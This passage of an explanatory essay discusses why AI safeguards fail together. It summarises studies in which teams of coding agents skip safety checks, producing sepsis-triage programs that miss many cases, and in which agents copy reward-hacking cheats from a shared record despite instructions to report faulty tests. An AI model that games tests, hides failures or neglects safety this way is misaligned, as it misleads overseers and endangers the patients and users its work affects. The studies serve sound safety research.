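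Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. The formula supports this. Suppose a developer has one safeguard that fails 1% of the time and can add either of two others. The first also fails 1% of the time, but its failures have a correlation of 0.3 with those of the existing safeguard, so the two fail together in 0.31% of cases. The second fails 10% of the time but independently of the existing safeguard, so those two fail together in 0.1% of cases, about a third as often.

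They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change. They want governments to fund approaches such as Scientist AI, because companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to pay for them.

The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, which they call exploratory. It counts conditions without estimating how likely each one is, although one shared weak point that arises would matter more than five that never do. Techniques that share a weak point also need not fail at the same time, since a condition qualifies if it creates any appreciable chance of failure. Dung and Mai warn in the text that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, which is inconsistent with the table. The comparison also leaves out monitors, sandboxes and other measures outside the model, which they consider promising because they work so differently.

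### Whether a correlated safeguard is still worth having

Safeguards do not have to be independent to be useful. Out of a million dangerous requests, a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time lets 10,000 through. Adding a second with the same failure rate reduces that to 3,070 if the correlation between their failures is 0.3, and to 8,020 if it is 0.8. Preventing two-thirds or even a fifth of the remaining harm could easily justify adding an inexpensive classifier.

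A developer who assumes that the safeguards fail independently expects 100 failures instead of 3,070 and might release a system that they would otherwise have held back. Correlation makes that estimate unreliable, but it is not a reason to remove the safeguard.

This defence applies when any one safeguard can block a request. But in a majority vote, weaker members that share an error can outvote a better one, as in the test on Colombian law.

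The reply also assumes that adding a safeguard leaves the existing one unchanged. If each checks less carefully because the other is there, the benefit can disappear. Suppose each fails 3% of the time instead of 1%, still with a correlation of 0.3. They fail together in 0.96% of cases (0.0009 + 0.3 × 0.0291), almost as often as the original safeguard failed alone.

### Agents that leave the check to someone else

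People often do less when others share the responsibility, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both targets at once, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

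Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message each other. Each arrangement ran about 30 times with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

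To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams with Mythos Preview did all three less often. Across the five models, single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours statistically explained 84% of it.

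This is good evidence that missed checks matter, but it does not show that the mere presence of others made the agents careless. The manager had given each coder only one part of the program, so a coder who stayed within that part was following instructions. A human bystander who fails to help usually has no such instructions.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work either. Teams did best when one coder was in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and the manager wrote a document on what safety required. On the sepsis task, this combination brought all five models' teams back to the level of a single agent.

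A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave weaker results. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which missed checks consistently explained part of the gap. Neither a model's ability nor its result on one task predicts how much safety it will lose in a team.

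RB1 has no counterpart to this, because a cell's good copy does not make less protein when a second copy is present. In the mouse retina the interaction goes the other way, since p107 becomes more abundant after pRB is lost.

### Cheating that spreads by example

An agent can also weaken the others by showing them how to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete properly and not to write code tailored to the tests.

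Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each member's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

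With figures like these, the product rule can fail badly. If four agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, all four would cheat on about one problem in 42,000 (0.07⁴). Suppose instead that they work in turn until one cheats, and each of the others then has a 94% chance of copying it. At least one agent cheats without seeing an example 25% of the time (1 − 0.93⁴). If the other three all see that cheat before they submit, they all copy it 83% of the time (0.94³). All four would therefore cheat on about one problem in five.

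Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round, and the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Seeing honest teammates fail could also lead agents to cheat. In a separate experiment,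 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, but GPT-5.6 Terra's only from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and each time it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. Every problem was a programming task with one bad test, so other kinds of misconduct may spread less easily.

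The closest parallel in RB1 is a cell that replaces its good copy of the gene with a duplicate of the faulty one. But that loss is permanent, and the fault cannot spread to neighbouring cells. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour while their weights stayed the same, and the change could be temporary. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, agents started a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

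Honest agents could slow the spread by warning the team early enough. A warning in the team's chat kept cheating down to 20% when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated despite the same warning when the record showed that it had been. Vaid therefore recommends checking code against hidden tests before marking it as accepted, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.
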